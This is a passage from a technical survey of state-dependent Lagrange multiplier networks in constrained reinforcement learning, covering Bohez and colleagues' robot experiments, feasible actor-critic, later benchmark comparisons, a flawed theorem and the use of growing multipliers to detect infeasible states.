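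The existing theory for multiplier networks mostly relies on assumptions that rule out these difficulties. Ma and colleagues assume strong duality for simplicity and point to their experiments as evidence that the method works where the assumption may fail. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is concave in the policy and the constraint is convex in it, and say that the occupation-measure argument is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints. Both assumptions fail in the example of the agent with two starts, which has only two states and two decisions.

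## The first learned multiplier networks

Dual ascent has to update a state's multiplier many times, but in a continuous space the learner almost never sees the same state twice. In February 2019, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this in *Value constrained model-free continuous control* by training one neural network that takes a state as input and outputs its multiplier. They assume that nearby states have similar multipliers, much as a critic network relies on nearby states having similar values. The network can then use what it learned at similar states to output a multiplier for a state the learner has never visited.

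### When neighbouring states share a multiplier

Write $\lambda_w(s)$ for a multiplier network with weights $w$. After sampling a state $s$, dual ascent changes the weights by $\alpha\,(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)$. For a small step, the multiplier at another state $s'$ then changes by about

$$\alpha\,\big(v_C^{\pi}(s)-d\big)\;\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(s').$$

If each state had its own entry in a table, the dot product would be zero for any two different states. In a network, it tends to be large for similar states, so a violation at one state also raises the multiplier at states similar to it. This greatly reduces the data needed when the correct multiplier changes gradually from state to state, as $\max(s-3,0)$ does in the earlier example.

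The assumption fails at the edge of an obstacle. The earlier car approaches at 10 m/s and commits to one constant deceleration. Its optimal multiplier with $x$ metres available is $5000/x^3$, which rises from 2.9 at 12 m to 4.9 at 10.1 m. At 9.9 m the car cannot stop, so dual ascent raises the multiplier forever. A network's output normally varies continuously with the state, so it cannot reproduce this jump. Either the multiplier at 9.9 m stays moderate or the multipliers at safe distances are too high. If the excess raises the multiplier at 12 m to 5, the car brakes at full force where 4.2 m/s² would be enough. Zhang and colleagues observe that multiplier networks can over-penalise safe regions near hazards in this way.

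Multipliers that are measures rather than functions are even harder to approximate. *Constrained Neural Parameterization for Optimization in Function Spaces* (2026) treats a control problem with a very irregular multiplier. It avoids learning the multiplier by building the constraint into the form of the network's output. Its control differs from a conventional solver's by about 1 per cent.

### A floor under the reward

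Bohez and colleagues were not mainly concerned with safety. Robots trained on reward alone often switch their motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out the machine. Because it is easier to name a minimum walking speed than a price per watt, they turned the usual CMDP around, minimising cost subject to a lower bound on reward:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]\ge \bar V\quad\text{in every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ visits.}$$

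Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the Q-functions for reward and cost. To require an average reward of $\bar r$ per step, the designer sets $\bar V=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. For example, a required speed of 0.5 m/s with a discount factor of 0.99 gives $\bar V=50$.

The statewise bound stops a robot from making up for long pauses with bursts of speed, but it does not guarantee the speed at each instant. The walking robot acts 100 times a second, so slowing down for a few steps barely lowers the discounted sum, and the robot can still satisfy the bound.

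The policy maximises, and the multiplier minimises,

$$Q_\lambda(s,a)=\lambda(s)\big(Q_r(s,a)-\bar V\big)-Q_c(s,a).$$

One critic network outputs $Q_r$, $Q_c$ and $\lambda(s)$ from shared layers. Training minimises the errors of the two value estimates plus a scaled loss for the multiplier. The multiplier loss treats $Q_r$ as fixed, because otherwise the critic could reduce this loss by distorting its reward estimate.

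### Keeping large multipliers under control

At the start of training the robot cannot walk, so the constraint fails everywhere and the multipliers grow. If the reward value is 0, the bound is 50 and the multiplier is 1,000, the first term of $Q_\lambda$ is −50,000. Swings of that size destabilise actor-critic training. Bohez and colleagues write the multiplier as an exponential, $\lambda=e^{\lambda'}$, which keeps it positive, and divide the objective by $1+\lambda$:

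$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\big(Q_r-\bar V\big)-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,Q_c.$$

The two weights are positive and add up to 1, so this is a convex combination of the reward term and the cost term. The same −50,000 shrinks to about −50. Within a single state the division does not change which action is best, since it scales the score of every action equally. Training starts with $\lambda'$ at a preset maximum, which puts nearly all the weight on reward, and the weight moves towards cost once the robot can do the task. (The pseudocode in the appendix cuts the multiplier off at zero instead of using an exponential.)

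The division does matter across states, however, because it gives less weight to states with large multipliers. Suppose two equally likely states share a policy setting $y$. One has a cost of $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$ and the other $\tfrac12y^2$, so the total cost is lowest at $y=\tfrac12$. If the first state also has a binding constraint on some other setting, with a multiplier of 1, the division halves the weight on its cost and moves the solution to $y=\tfrac13$. The constraint still holds, but the total cost is no longer the lowest possible. A scalar multiplier avoids this problem because the division then scales all states equally.

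### Bounds that a state cannot meet

Bohez and colleagues warn that a fixed bound may be impossible to satisfy in some states, such as when a pendulum must first swing up. Suppose the reward is 1 per step when the pendulum is upright and 0 otherwise, with a required average of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.99. The value must then be at least 90. A pendulum that needs $n$ steps to swing up can achieve at most $100\times0.99^n$, which is 61 for $n=50$ and falls below 90 once $n$ exceeds 10. No policy can therefore satisfy the constraint from most positions, and the multiplier rises to its preset maximum.

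Capping the multipliers at $R$ is equivalent to relaxing the constraint and adding a penalty of $R$ per unit of violation. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Everywhere Learning* for supervised learning, where each data point has its own constraint. The penalty tends to concentrate violations on few data points. For the hanging pendulum, the cap produces sensible behaviour, because nearly all the weight is on reward and the policy swings up as fast as it can. But a cap can also allow violations in a state where the constraint could have been satisfied, if satisfying it requires a multiplier above $R$.

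Bohez and colleagues suggest letting the bound vary with the state, although the designer must then know what each state allows. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) derives its varying bound from data, using a multiplier network to limit how far a robot's policy departs from a model of human corrections. The bound is looser in states where that model's actions vary more.

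### The walking robot

Bohez and colleagues first tested constrained training on standard simulated tasks, with a bound of 0.9 on the expected reward per step. A humanoid trained this way to stand up and stay standing used 80 per cent less control effort than one trained with the benchmark's own fixed penalty on effort, and earned about the same reward (0.96 against 0.95).

The comparison between scalar and state-dependent multipliers used a simulation of the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg. The robot walked over rough ground with random pushes, noisy sensors and a 20-millisecond delay. Reward was forward speed and cost was motor power, with an extra penalty when the legs hit the body. The target speed was at least 0.5 m/s. During training with the scalar multiplier, the robot swung widely between walking too slowly on little power and too fast on a lot, though training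 eventually converged. With the state-dependent multiplier, the robot tracked the target more closely and used slightly less power, and the multiplier's values were lower on average.

These results come from training curves of average speed, which cannot show whether the bound held in each state. The smoother training may also depend on the set-up, because Zhang and colleagues argue that replacing a scalar multiplier with a network generally makes oscillation worse.

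Bohez and colleagues also compared the trained policies with ones trained using fixed penalties. For this baseline, they capped the reward at the target speed and subtracted power times a constant weight. They tried four weights, and 0.001 came closest to the target speed at every setting. Each figure below is an average over four training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Target speed (m/s) | Fixed weight: overshoot (m/s) | Fixed weight: power (W) | Learned multiplier: overshoot (m/s) | Learned multiplier: power (W) |
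|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 104 | 0.01 | 127 |
| 0.2 | −0.01 | 210 | 0.03 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 155 | 0.04 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 196 | 0.05 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 251 | 0.05 | 143 |

The learned multiplier reduced power use by 32 to 49 per cent at the four higher speeds. A weight of 0.003 left the robot standing still, so a value in between might have done better than any of the four. Training did not always find the gait that used the least power. A policy that keeps to at least 0.3 m/s also satisfies a bound of 0.1 m/s, yet runs with the 0.1 m/s bound used 127 W, compared with 90 W for the 0.3 m/s bound. The baselines had fixed penalties, so the table measures the benefit of adjusting the multiplier automatically, not of making it depend on the state.

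### Multipliers for a chosen target

Training a new policy for every speed is wasteful, so Bohez and colleagues also gave the target $z$ to the policy and the critic as an input. The multiplier becomes $\lambda(s,z)$, and one policy covers a range of bounds. They drew targets between 0 and 0.5 m/s during training. A video on the project page, *Success at any cost*, shows the simulated robot speeding up and slowing down as the target changes during an episode.

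Within the training range, average speed was 0 to 0.05 m/s above the target. At 0.5 m/s, this flexibility raised power use to 361 W, compared with 143 W for policies trained only for that speed. The general policy changed speed mainly by lengthening its stride, whereas the dedicated policies could each use a different gait.

At a target of 0.6 m/s, outside the training range, the robot averaged only 0.56 m/s and power rose to 774 W. Bohez and colleagues blame the longer strides, which made the robot's legs collide in ways they had not at lower speeds. The policy and the multiplier were both extrapolating, so the test does not show how much of the failure the multiplier caused.

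### Keeping a cube in view

The last experiment trained a real seven-joint Sawyer arm. The arm held a 5 cm cube and had to move it to random points in a small workspace while a camera tracked markers on the cube. Obstacles in front of the camera could hide the markers, and so could turning the wrist the wrong way. The objective was to get close to the target, and the constraint required at least one marker to be visible 95 per cent of the time.

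For about the first 200 training steps, the multiplier put all the weight on visibility. Once the arm reached the 95 per cent bound, the weight shifted towards reaching and ended at roughly 80 per cent reaching and 20 per cent visibility, averaged over states. The arm learned to follow the outline of an obstacle and to keep the cube turned towards the camera. It received no camera images, so it had to find the blocked areas by trial and error. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training. Bohez and colleagues did not run a scalar multiplier on the arm for comparison.

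### The same idea in supervised learning

In *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* (2020), Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues developed a similar method for fairness problems. A designer may want to limit a classifier's error rate for every combination of race percentages in a community, or want a search engine to treat two groups of documents alike for every query. If each query has its own constraint and new queries keep arriving, a separate multiplier for each constraint would be updated only once. They instead describe each constraint by a list of features and train a model that maps the features to a multiplier.

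Their analysis of simple models explains what happens when the model is too crude. If several constraints share one multiplier, the Lagrangian enforces only their average. More generally, a multiplier model that is linear in $k$ non-negative weights enforces $k$ weighted averages of the constraints. The earlier example with $s$ uniform on $[1,5]$ and a limit of 3 on the action shows the effect. Divide the interval into equal parts and give each part one multiplier:

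| Number of multipliers | Average reward | Share of states over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.31 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| One per state | −0.33 | none | 0 |

Going from two multipliers to four halves the largest violation but leaves just as many states in violation. Narasimhan and colleagues call this kind of decline failing gracefully and expect neural networks to behave similarly, though they prove it only for the simple models. Their main theorem guarantees a nearly optimal objective and small violations, but the guarantee on violations covers only combinations that the multiplier model can express, so the violation of a single constraint could still be large.

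They tested multiplier models of increasing size on a classifier that labels US communities as high or low in crime, with error limits for 535 overlapping groups. They measured the violation at the 95th percentile, which all but the worst 5 per cent of groups stay within. On the training data, it was 3 percentage points with a single shared multiplier and −2 with a network of three hidden layers, so the classifier trained with the network met nearly all the limits. On new data, it was 5 points with the network, 11 with the shared multiplier and 9 with no constraints. The classifier trained with the network had a higher overall error rate, at 21 per cent, than the one trained without constraints, at 15 per cent.

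### Who proposed it first

Bohez and colleagues' 2019 paper is the earliest to present the idea as its own. One of its listed contributions is showing that a neural network can represent state-dependent multipliers in large continuous spaces. In July of that year, *Model-Free Unsupervised Learning for Optimization Problems with Constraints* also used a network for a multiplier function, in constrained optimisation problems such as scheduling users. In 2020, Narasimhan and colleagues wrote that they were introducing the idea of multipliers produced by a model, and cited neither paper. Their theory and use of constraint features were new, but both earlier papers had already used a multiplier network.

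Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have mostly credited later work for the multiplier network. In 2021, Ma and colleagues presented feasible actor-critic as the first model-free method for statewise safety, again without citing the earlier work, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the multiplier network to them. Ma and colleagues' claim holds if "safety" means a limit on harm from every feasible starting state, which Bohez and colleagues did not study. But the underlying constraint is the same, since changing the sign turns a lower bound on reward into an upper bound on cost.

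## Feasible actor-critic

Feasible actor-critic, which Ma and colleagues published in May 2021, applies a multiplier network to safety. It extends soft actor-critic with two more networks, one that predicts future cost and one that outputs $\lambda(s)$. It aims to learn a policy that keeps the cost value within the limit from every feasible starting state. In states where no policy can do that, the multiplier keeps growing until cost outweighs reward, and the policy then only minimises cost.

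### How the networks train each other

Soft actor-critic already has a policy $\pi_\theta$, which outputs a probability distribution over actions, and two reward critics. It uses the lower of the two critics' estimates because an actor tends to exploit overestimates. The algorithm automatically tunes a temperature $\alpha$, which sets the size of the bonus for randomness. All the networks learn from random batches of 256 transitions from the replay buffer $\mathcal B$.

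The critics go first. The reward critics train exactly as in soft actor-critic. The cost critic $Q_C$ moves towards the target

$$c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q_C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ comes from the current policy and $\bar Q_C$ is a slow-moving copy of the cost critic that keeps the target steady. There is only one cost critic, so nothing corrects for underestimates of cost, which the policy will also exploit. Zhang and colleagues later trained two and kept the higher estimate.

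Next, the policy minimises the loss

$$J_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal B,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\,|\,s)-Q(s,a)+\lambda_\xi(s)\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\Big].$$

The first term favours randomness, the second favours reward and the third charges the action for its future cost at the price $\lambda_\xi(s)$. The limit $d$ does not depend on the policy, so it drops out of the policy's gradient. It matters only for the multiplier network, whose weights $\xi$ climb the third term:

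$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+\beta\,\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)\,\nabla_\xi\lambda_\xi(s).$$

Suppose the limit in some state is 10 and the agent has two routes. The fast one has a reward value of 20 and a cost value of 14, and the slow one has 17 and 9. The fast route scores higher as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.6, but it exceeds the limit by 4, so the multiplier rises while the agent takes it. Above 0.6 the agent switches to the slow route, which is 1 below the limit, and the multiplier falls. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route a fifth of the time, since $0.2\times14+0.8\times9=10$. Without the bonus for randomness, the agent could only approximate this mixture by switching back and forth. With the bonus, at a temperature of 1, it takes the fast route with probability 0.2 when $\lambda\approx0.88$, so the policy and the multiplier can both settle.

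### Slower multipliers and a late start

Ma and colleagues found that plain alternating updates converge poorly, so they update the networks at different intervals. On their speed-limit tasks, they update the policy at every second critic update and the multiplier network at every sixth. On the Safety Gym tasks, the intervals are 4 and 12. In both cases, the policy has three updates to adjust to new multipliers before they change again.

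Feasible actor-critic also delays training the multiplier network until the estimated cost values approach the limit. Early in training, the policy is almost random and the cost critic is inaccurate, so multipliers learned then would reflect violations that may soon disappear.

The learning rates partly offset this caution. The policy's rate falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001 over training, while the multiplier network's falls from 0.00005 to 0.000005. Allowing for the update intervals, the multiplier weights change about half as fast as the policy weights at the start of training, but about 1.7 times as fast by the end. Ma and colleagues list oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates as unsolved problems of the method.

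### Start states in the theory, stored states in training

The statewise Lagrangian averages over start states, but the algorithm samples states from the replay buffer. This makes a positive limit stricter and also changes which multiplier applies to which decision. In the Lagrangian, a start state's multiplier applies to every cost in the episodes that begin there, whereas in the policy loss, $\lambda(s)$ applies only to the action taken in $s$, and later actions use the multipliers of their own states.

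This can leave the constraint violated at a feasible state. Suppose the agent starts in $x$, where its only action has cost 5 and leads to $z$. At $z$ it can choose a route with cost 8 or a less rewarding one with cost 4. The limit is 10, without discounting. Both routes from $z$ are within the limit, so $\lambda(z)$ is zero and the agent takes the more rewarding one. The total cost from $x$ is then 13, so $\lambda(x)$ rises, but the agent's behaviour stays the same because it has only one action at $x$. The multiplier grows forever, as it would in an infeasible state, although the other route would have kept the total to 9.

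A real multiplier network might carry some of the increase at $x$ over to $z$, but only if the two states have similar features. The problem disappears when the limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, because then any avoidable cost after $z$ also violates the limit at $z$. This exception does not cover Ma and colleagues' Safety Gym tasks, which have a limit of 10.

### Robots with a speed limit

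In their first experiments, Ma and colleagues trained three simulated robots to walk or run as well as they could at a speed of at most 1.5. They compared their algorithm with three methods that limit average cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update to a small region and tries to satisfy the constraint each time. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each combine a standard policy-gradient method with a scalar multiplier. The table shows the return and speed at the end of training, averaged over five runs.

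| Robot | Feasible actor-critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1318 at 1.46 | 1303 at 1.41 | 967 at 1.43 | 1180 at 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 1651 at 1.30 | 979 at 1.32 | 1483 at 1.67 | 460 at 1.50 |
| Ant | 2121 at 1.48 | 1898 at 1.44 | 2017 at 1.52 | 1646 at 1.43 |

Feasible actor-critic had the highest return on all three robots and kept the average speed under the limit. On HalfCheetah, its lead over CPO was negligible, since CPO's returns had a standard deviation of 120. On Walker2d and Ant, it was well ahead of the baselines that kept to the limit. Its speed on Walker2d varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so some runs may have exceeded the limit of 1.5.

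These are average speeds, so they cannot show whether the limit held from each state. For that the Safety Gym experiments are more informative.

### Fewer dangerous episodes, lower returns

In Point-Button, a point robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, and in Car-Goal, a car drives to a series of targets. An episode counts as dangerous if its danger rate exceeds the limit of 10 per cent of steps. The returns and average danger rates below come from five training runs, and the last column comes from 100 test episodes with the final networks.

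| Task | Algorithm | Return | Dangerous steps (%) | Dangerous episodes per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible actor-critic | 17.08 | 6.4 | 3 |
| | CPO | 25.67 | 13.2 | 73 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 | 10.5 | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 | 11.1 | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible actor-critic | 7.51 | 6.1 | 8 |
| | CPO | 18.62 | 16.7 | 77 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 | 12.3 | 69 |
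| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 | 9.8 | 47 |

Feasible actor-critic's large drop in dangerous episodes came with a large drop in return, which was 9 to 33 per cent below the baselines' on Point-Button and 32 to 60 per cent below on Car-Goal. With a scalar multiplier, about half of a batch of states had estimated cost values over the limit, whereas with feasible actor-critic most were under it. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to infeasible states in the batch.

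It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the multiplier network. Feasible actor-critic's average danger was only about 6 per cent, against a limit of 10 per cent, and any method that lowers the average that far will probably have fewer episodes above 10 per cent. The comparison doesn't include a scalar multiplier with its limit tightened to 6 per cent, which would have been a natural control.

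Feasible actor-critic also uses a different base learner from the three baselines. The baselines are on-policy methods, which discard their data after each policy update, while feasible actor-critic reuses old data from its buffer and adds a bonus for randomness. Ma and colleagues did not include soft actor-critic with a scalar multiplier, which would have isolated the effect of $\lambda(s)$.

### A theorem that promises too much

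Ma and colleagues state a theorem that the best reward under the statewise constraint is at least as high as under the average constraint. But they also show correctly that, when every start is feasible, the statewise constraint allows only a subset of the policies that the average constraint allows, so its best reward can't be higher. Both results can then hold only if the two best rewards are equal. In the earlier example with $s$ uniform on $[1,5]$, the best reward is −1/3 under the statewise constraint and 0 under the average constraint.

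The mistake is in the proof in the June 2021 version. Let $G(\lambda,s)$ be the lowest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach from state $s$ when the multiplier is $\lambda$. To show that $G$ is concave in $s$, the proof uses a false lemma, that minimising a jointly convex function of two variables over one of them leaves a concave function of the other. The resulting function is convex, as when minimising $x^2+y^2$ over $y$ leaves $x^2$.

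The lemma resembles a true statement, that $G$ is always concave in $\lambda$. This holds because the Lagrangian for a fixed policy is linear in $\lambda$, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave. But the Lagrangian need not be linear in the state, so the same argument does not extend to the state.

The proof then applies the lemma a second time, to conclude that $\max_\lambda G(\lambda,s)$ is concave in $s$ too. That would make its value at the average state at least as large as its average over all states, which is the inequality the theorem needs. In the example,

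$$G(\lambda,s)=\lambda(s-3)-\tfrac12\lambda^2,\qquad \max_{\lambda\ge0}G(\lambda,s)=\tfrac12\max(s-3,0)^2.$$

Here $G$ is linear in $s$, so the first use of the lemma causes no error, but the maximum is convex. The proof requires the maximum's value at the average state to be at least its average over all states, but the value at the average state, $s=3$, is 0 and the average is 1/3.

The higher returns of feasible actor-critic on the speed-limit tasks are not evidence for the theorem. Its average speed was under 1.5 on all three robots, so its policies also satisfied a limit on average speed. A perfect learner with only the average constraint would therefore have scored at least as well. The baselines scored lower because their training did not find the best policy their constraint allowed.

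### Comparisons on the same base learner

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by a separate group, reports the comparison that the original experiments lacked. It implements feasible actor-critic and a scalar-multiplier method, both on TD3, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. Costs were 0 or 1, and the limit on the discounted cost was 0.1, which corresponds to danger in about one step in a thousand. A limit this close to zero largely avoids the problem with later states described above.

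Each method was trained five times on two driving tasks. In the first, a simple race car had to stay below 1.5 m/s. The return was 632 with the multiplier network and 566 with the scalar multiplier, with about the same number of violations per episode (7.8 and 7.3). The second task used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with twice the usual traffic. Using the network instead of the scalar cut violations per episode from 9.2 to 3.3, but the share of successful drives fell from 74 to 68 per cent.

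The same group (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) extended the comparison to six tasks in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023), again with five runs each. Each row of the table gives the return and the percentage of unsafe steps at the end of training.

| Task | Scalar: return | Scalar: unsafe steps (%) | Network: return | Network: unsafe steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
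| Ant with a speed limit | 897.3 | 27.2 | 978.8 | 1.1 |
| Balancing a cart-pole | 231.6 | 0.03 | 214.2 | 0.02 |
| Drone following a path | 240.5 | 5.8 | 218.3 | 6.3 |
| Safety Gym point robot | 12.3 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 1.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 0.77 | 6.3 | 0.92 | 3.5 |
| Driving in traffic | 0.74 | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.7 |

The network had the lower rate of unsafe steps on five tasks and the lower return on four. Only the ant and driving tasks show a difference in safety larger than the 95 per cent confidence intervals allow for. The driving result almost certainly comes from the same runs as the 2022 result, so it is not new evidence. For every method that both papers tested, the unsafe percentage equals the 2022 figure for violations per episode divided by 500.

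Counting every step of training, the multiplier network had fewer unsafe steps than the scalar multiplier on all six tasks. On the cart-pole, the rate was 2.1 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for the scalar. Some of this difference may be because the network's multiplier starts higher. In the *SafeRL-Kit* settings, the scalar multiplier begins at zero, whereas the network's output passes through a softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, which keeps it positive and gives about 0.69 for an untrained network. At the learning rate used, and with a constant violation of 5, the scalar would need nearly 14,000 updates to reach that value.

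Both papers report that training is sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, especially when the multiplier is a network. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang and colleagues recommend a rate far below the policy's and use one thirtieth of the policy's rate. Ma and colleagues had set the multiplier's rate above the policy's. The multiplier network adds no computation when the trained policy runs, because only training uses the multipliers. In the 2023 tests, a decision took half a millisecond, the same as with unconstrained TD3.

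### More reward and more cost on an on-policy base

The multiplier function also works with on-policy learners. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds a multiplier function to PPO for motion planning in autonomous driving. The largest comparison of this kind is *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that builds every method on TRPO, an on-policy algorithm. It covers 45 combinations of robot, task and hazard, with a cost target of zero and two training runs for each.

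The results were the opposite of those in the off-policy tests. The multiplier network produced higher reward than a scalar multiplier in 36 of the 45 combinations and higher cost in 32. For example, when the four-legged Ant had to reach goals among static hazards, the network had a return of 48.3 and a cost of 5.7, compared with 35.0 and 2.8 for the scalar multiplier. Unconstrained TRPO had a return of 59.4 and a cost of 8.0.

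Two features of the set-up make this weak evidence against statewise multipliers. With a target of zero, dual ascent can raise the multipliers but never lower them, so the method whose multiplier grows faster tends to have lower cost and lower reward, whether or not the multiplier depends on the state. GUARD also used different learning rates, 0.005 for the scalar multiplier and 0.0001 for the multiplier network. These rates are not directly comparable, since one step changes thousands of network weights, but nothing ensures that the multipliers grew at similar speeds.

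The other feature is the objective. As printed, it multiplies $\lambda(s)$ by the policy's average violation, instead of the violation from state $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda(s)\,(C(\pi)-d)\big]=\mathbb{E}_s[\lambda(s)]\,(C(\pi)-d).$$

Only the mean of the multipliers then matters, so the network has the same effect as a single scalar multiplier. If the code follows the formula, the benchmark did not test a statewise constraint.

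Zhang and colleagues retested feasible actor-critic in their 2026 work on the augmented Lagrangian, comparing it with a baseline that used a scalar multiplier and the same soft actor-critic base. They found that both methods oscillated strongly and that feasible actor-critic was too cautious on the harder button-pressing tasks.

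## Growing multipliers as a sign that a state cannot be made safe

Ma and colleagues use the growth of multipliers to detect infeasible states. After training, they classify a state as infeasible if the multiplier network's output for it is very large. A reliable detector would be useful for deciding where a robot may start or when to warn an operator.

### The divergence argument

In an infeasible state $s$, the violation $v_C^{\pi}(s)-d$ is positive for every policy $\pi$. Every dual ascent update therefore raises $\lambda(s)$, and Ma and colleagues conclude that $\lambda(s)$ goes to infinity. *Towards Constraint-aware Learning for Resource Allocation in NFV Networks* (2024) makes the same argument about resource allocation in communication networks, where one problem instance with no feasible solution can drive the multiplier to infinity.

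The multiplier can rise at every update and still stay bounded, so three more conditions are needed to conclude that it grows without limit. First, the violation must stay above some fixed $\delta>0$, which it does if some policy attains the lowest possible cost. Second, the learner must keep updating the state, with step sizes that add up to infinity. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the multiplier then rises by at least $\alpha\delta N$ over $N$ updates. Yu and colleagues assume step sizes with an infinite sum in their convergence proof, but acknowledge that a finite training run cannot meet this condition. Third, the state needs its own multiplier, because if a network represents the multipliers, updates at other states also change $\lambda(s)$ and can cancel the rise.

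Ma and colleagues combine this result with complementary slackness to read the multiplier as follows:

| Multiplier | Position of the state |
|---|---|
| Zero | Inside the feasible region |
| Positive and finite | On the boundary of the feasible region |
| Infinite | Outside the feasible region |

The middle row is only approximate, because a positive multiplier means that the trained policy's cost is exactly at the limit. This can happen because higher-cost actions earn more reward, even if a safer policy could stay well below the limit.

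The last row has a bigger problem. The argument shows that multipliers grow in infeasible states, but detecting infeasibility this way also requires multipliers to stay bounded in feasible states. They do not always do so. In the earlier problem where all states share one action, the multiplier at a feasible state grows without bound.

### A threshold of 2

A network cannot output an infinite multiplier, so Ma and colleagues treat any multiplier above 2 as infinite in their Safety Gym tasks. They derive this threshold from the condition that, at an optimum, the reward gradient and the cost gradient times the multiplier cancel out. The multiplier should therefore be about as large as the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient, which they estimate from the average size of each. They call the result a heuristic and leave a more careful design to future work.

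Two episodes, each from a different task, illustrate the detector. In the Point-Button episode, the multiplier exceeds 2 when the robot meets moving blocks. The robot turns and waits for the blocks to pass. Once they have, the multiplier quickly falls below the threshold, and the robot steers around some static obstacles. The multiplier drops to zero as the robot approaches its target along a clear path. In the Car-Goal episode, the multiplier is positive but finite while the car goes around obstacles, and zero once the way is clear.

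The multiplier clearly responds to danger in these episodes, but the episodes do not establish that the first state was infeasible. If waiting was enough to keep the robot's expected cost within the limit, a safe policy existed and the high multiplier was a false alarm. Settling the question would require independently calculating the lowest expected cost attainable from that state.

### An example with impossible states

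Such a calculation is easy in the earlier example, where $s$ is uniform on $[1,5]$, the reward is $-\tfrac12(a-s)^2$, and the action must satisfy $a\le3$. If the action also physically cannot go below $s-1$, states with $s>4$ are infeasible because even the lowest possible action exceeds 3.

For a given multiplier, the best action is

$$a=\max(s-\lambda,\;s-1).$$

Once the multiplier reaches 1, the action is at its minimum. In a feasible state, the multiplier settles at $\max(s-3,0)$, which is at most 1. In an infeasible state, it passes 1 and then, with a step size of 0.1, rises by $0.1(s-4)$ per step. The table shows the multiplier when dual ascent starts from zero.

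| State | Feasible | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.9 | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4.01 | no | 1.06 | 1.96 |
| 5 | no | 10.3 | 100.3 |
| 3.5, with the reward multiplied by 10 | yes | 3.2 | 5.0 |

The multiplier takes about 10 steps to rise from 1 to 2 at $s=5$, but about 1,000 steps at $s=4.01$, because the smallest possible violation there is only 0.01. A threshold of 2 therefore misses a band of infeasible states just above 4, and the band's width is inversely proportional to the length of training. Operators most need the detector in these states, since the danger at $s=5$ is easier to see.

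The last row shows a false alarm. Multiplying the reward by 10 does not change which states are feasible, but the multiplier must be ten times as large to constrain the action. At $s=3.5$ it settles at 5, well above the threshold. It settles above the threshold at every feasible state above 3.2, and these states make up more than a quarter of the feasible region.

Ma and colleagues' gradient ratio adjusts for the scale of the reward, but averaging makes it too low here. With the original reward and the final policy, the reward gradient with respect to the action has an average size of 0.375 over all states, and the cost gradient is always 1. The threshold would therefore be 0.375, but feasible states have multipliers of up to 1. The threshold should be based on the largest ratio in any feasible state, but finding that ratio requires knowing which states are feasible.

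### When training misleads the detector

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy responds perfectly to the multiplier. But a poorly trained policy produces the same persistent violation as an infeasible state. Yang and colleagues name two causes of infeasibility in practice, imperfect training and a badly designed constraint. In their braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps leads the car into an unavoidable violation, but after 10,000 steps the policy keeps the car safe from the same kind of starting state. A policy's feasible region typically starts small and grows during training.

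The multiplier adds up violations during training. Suppose that at $s=3.5$ the policy ignores the constraint for the first 100 updates and chooses $a=3.5$, so the multiplier rises to 5. If the policy then becomes perfect and chooses the lowest action, 2.5, the multiplier takes another 60 updates to fall to 2. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* presents this slowness as an advantage, because a slow multiplier still reflects earlier policies that made a state safe. But it also reflects early failures, as in this example.

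If the limit on accumulated cost is zero, dual ascent never lowers a multiplier, so any increase caused by early failures is permanent. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that feasible actor-critic with a zero limit generally gave up reward to reduce cost. Needlessly high multipliers in feasible states would produce this pattern, but the experiments did not measure the multipliers.

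A network also blurs the edge of the feasible region. If it gives all states between 3.8 and 4.2 the same multiplier, the slack in the feasible half offsets the violations in the infeasible half. The shared multiplier then settles at 1, and the infeasible states are not flagged. If the shared interval is instead 3.9 to 4.3, the average violation stays positive and the multiplier grows without bound, which flags the whole interval, including the quarter that is feasible.

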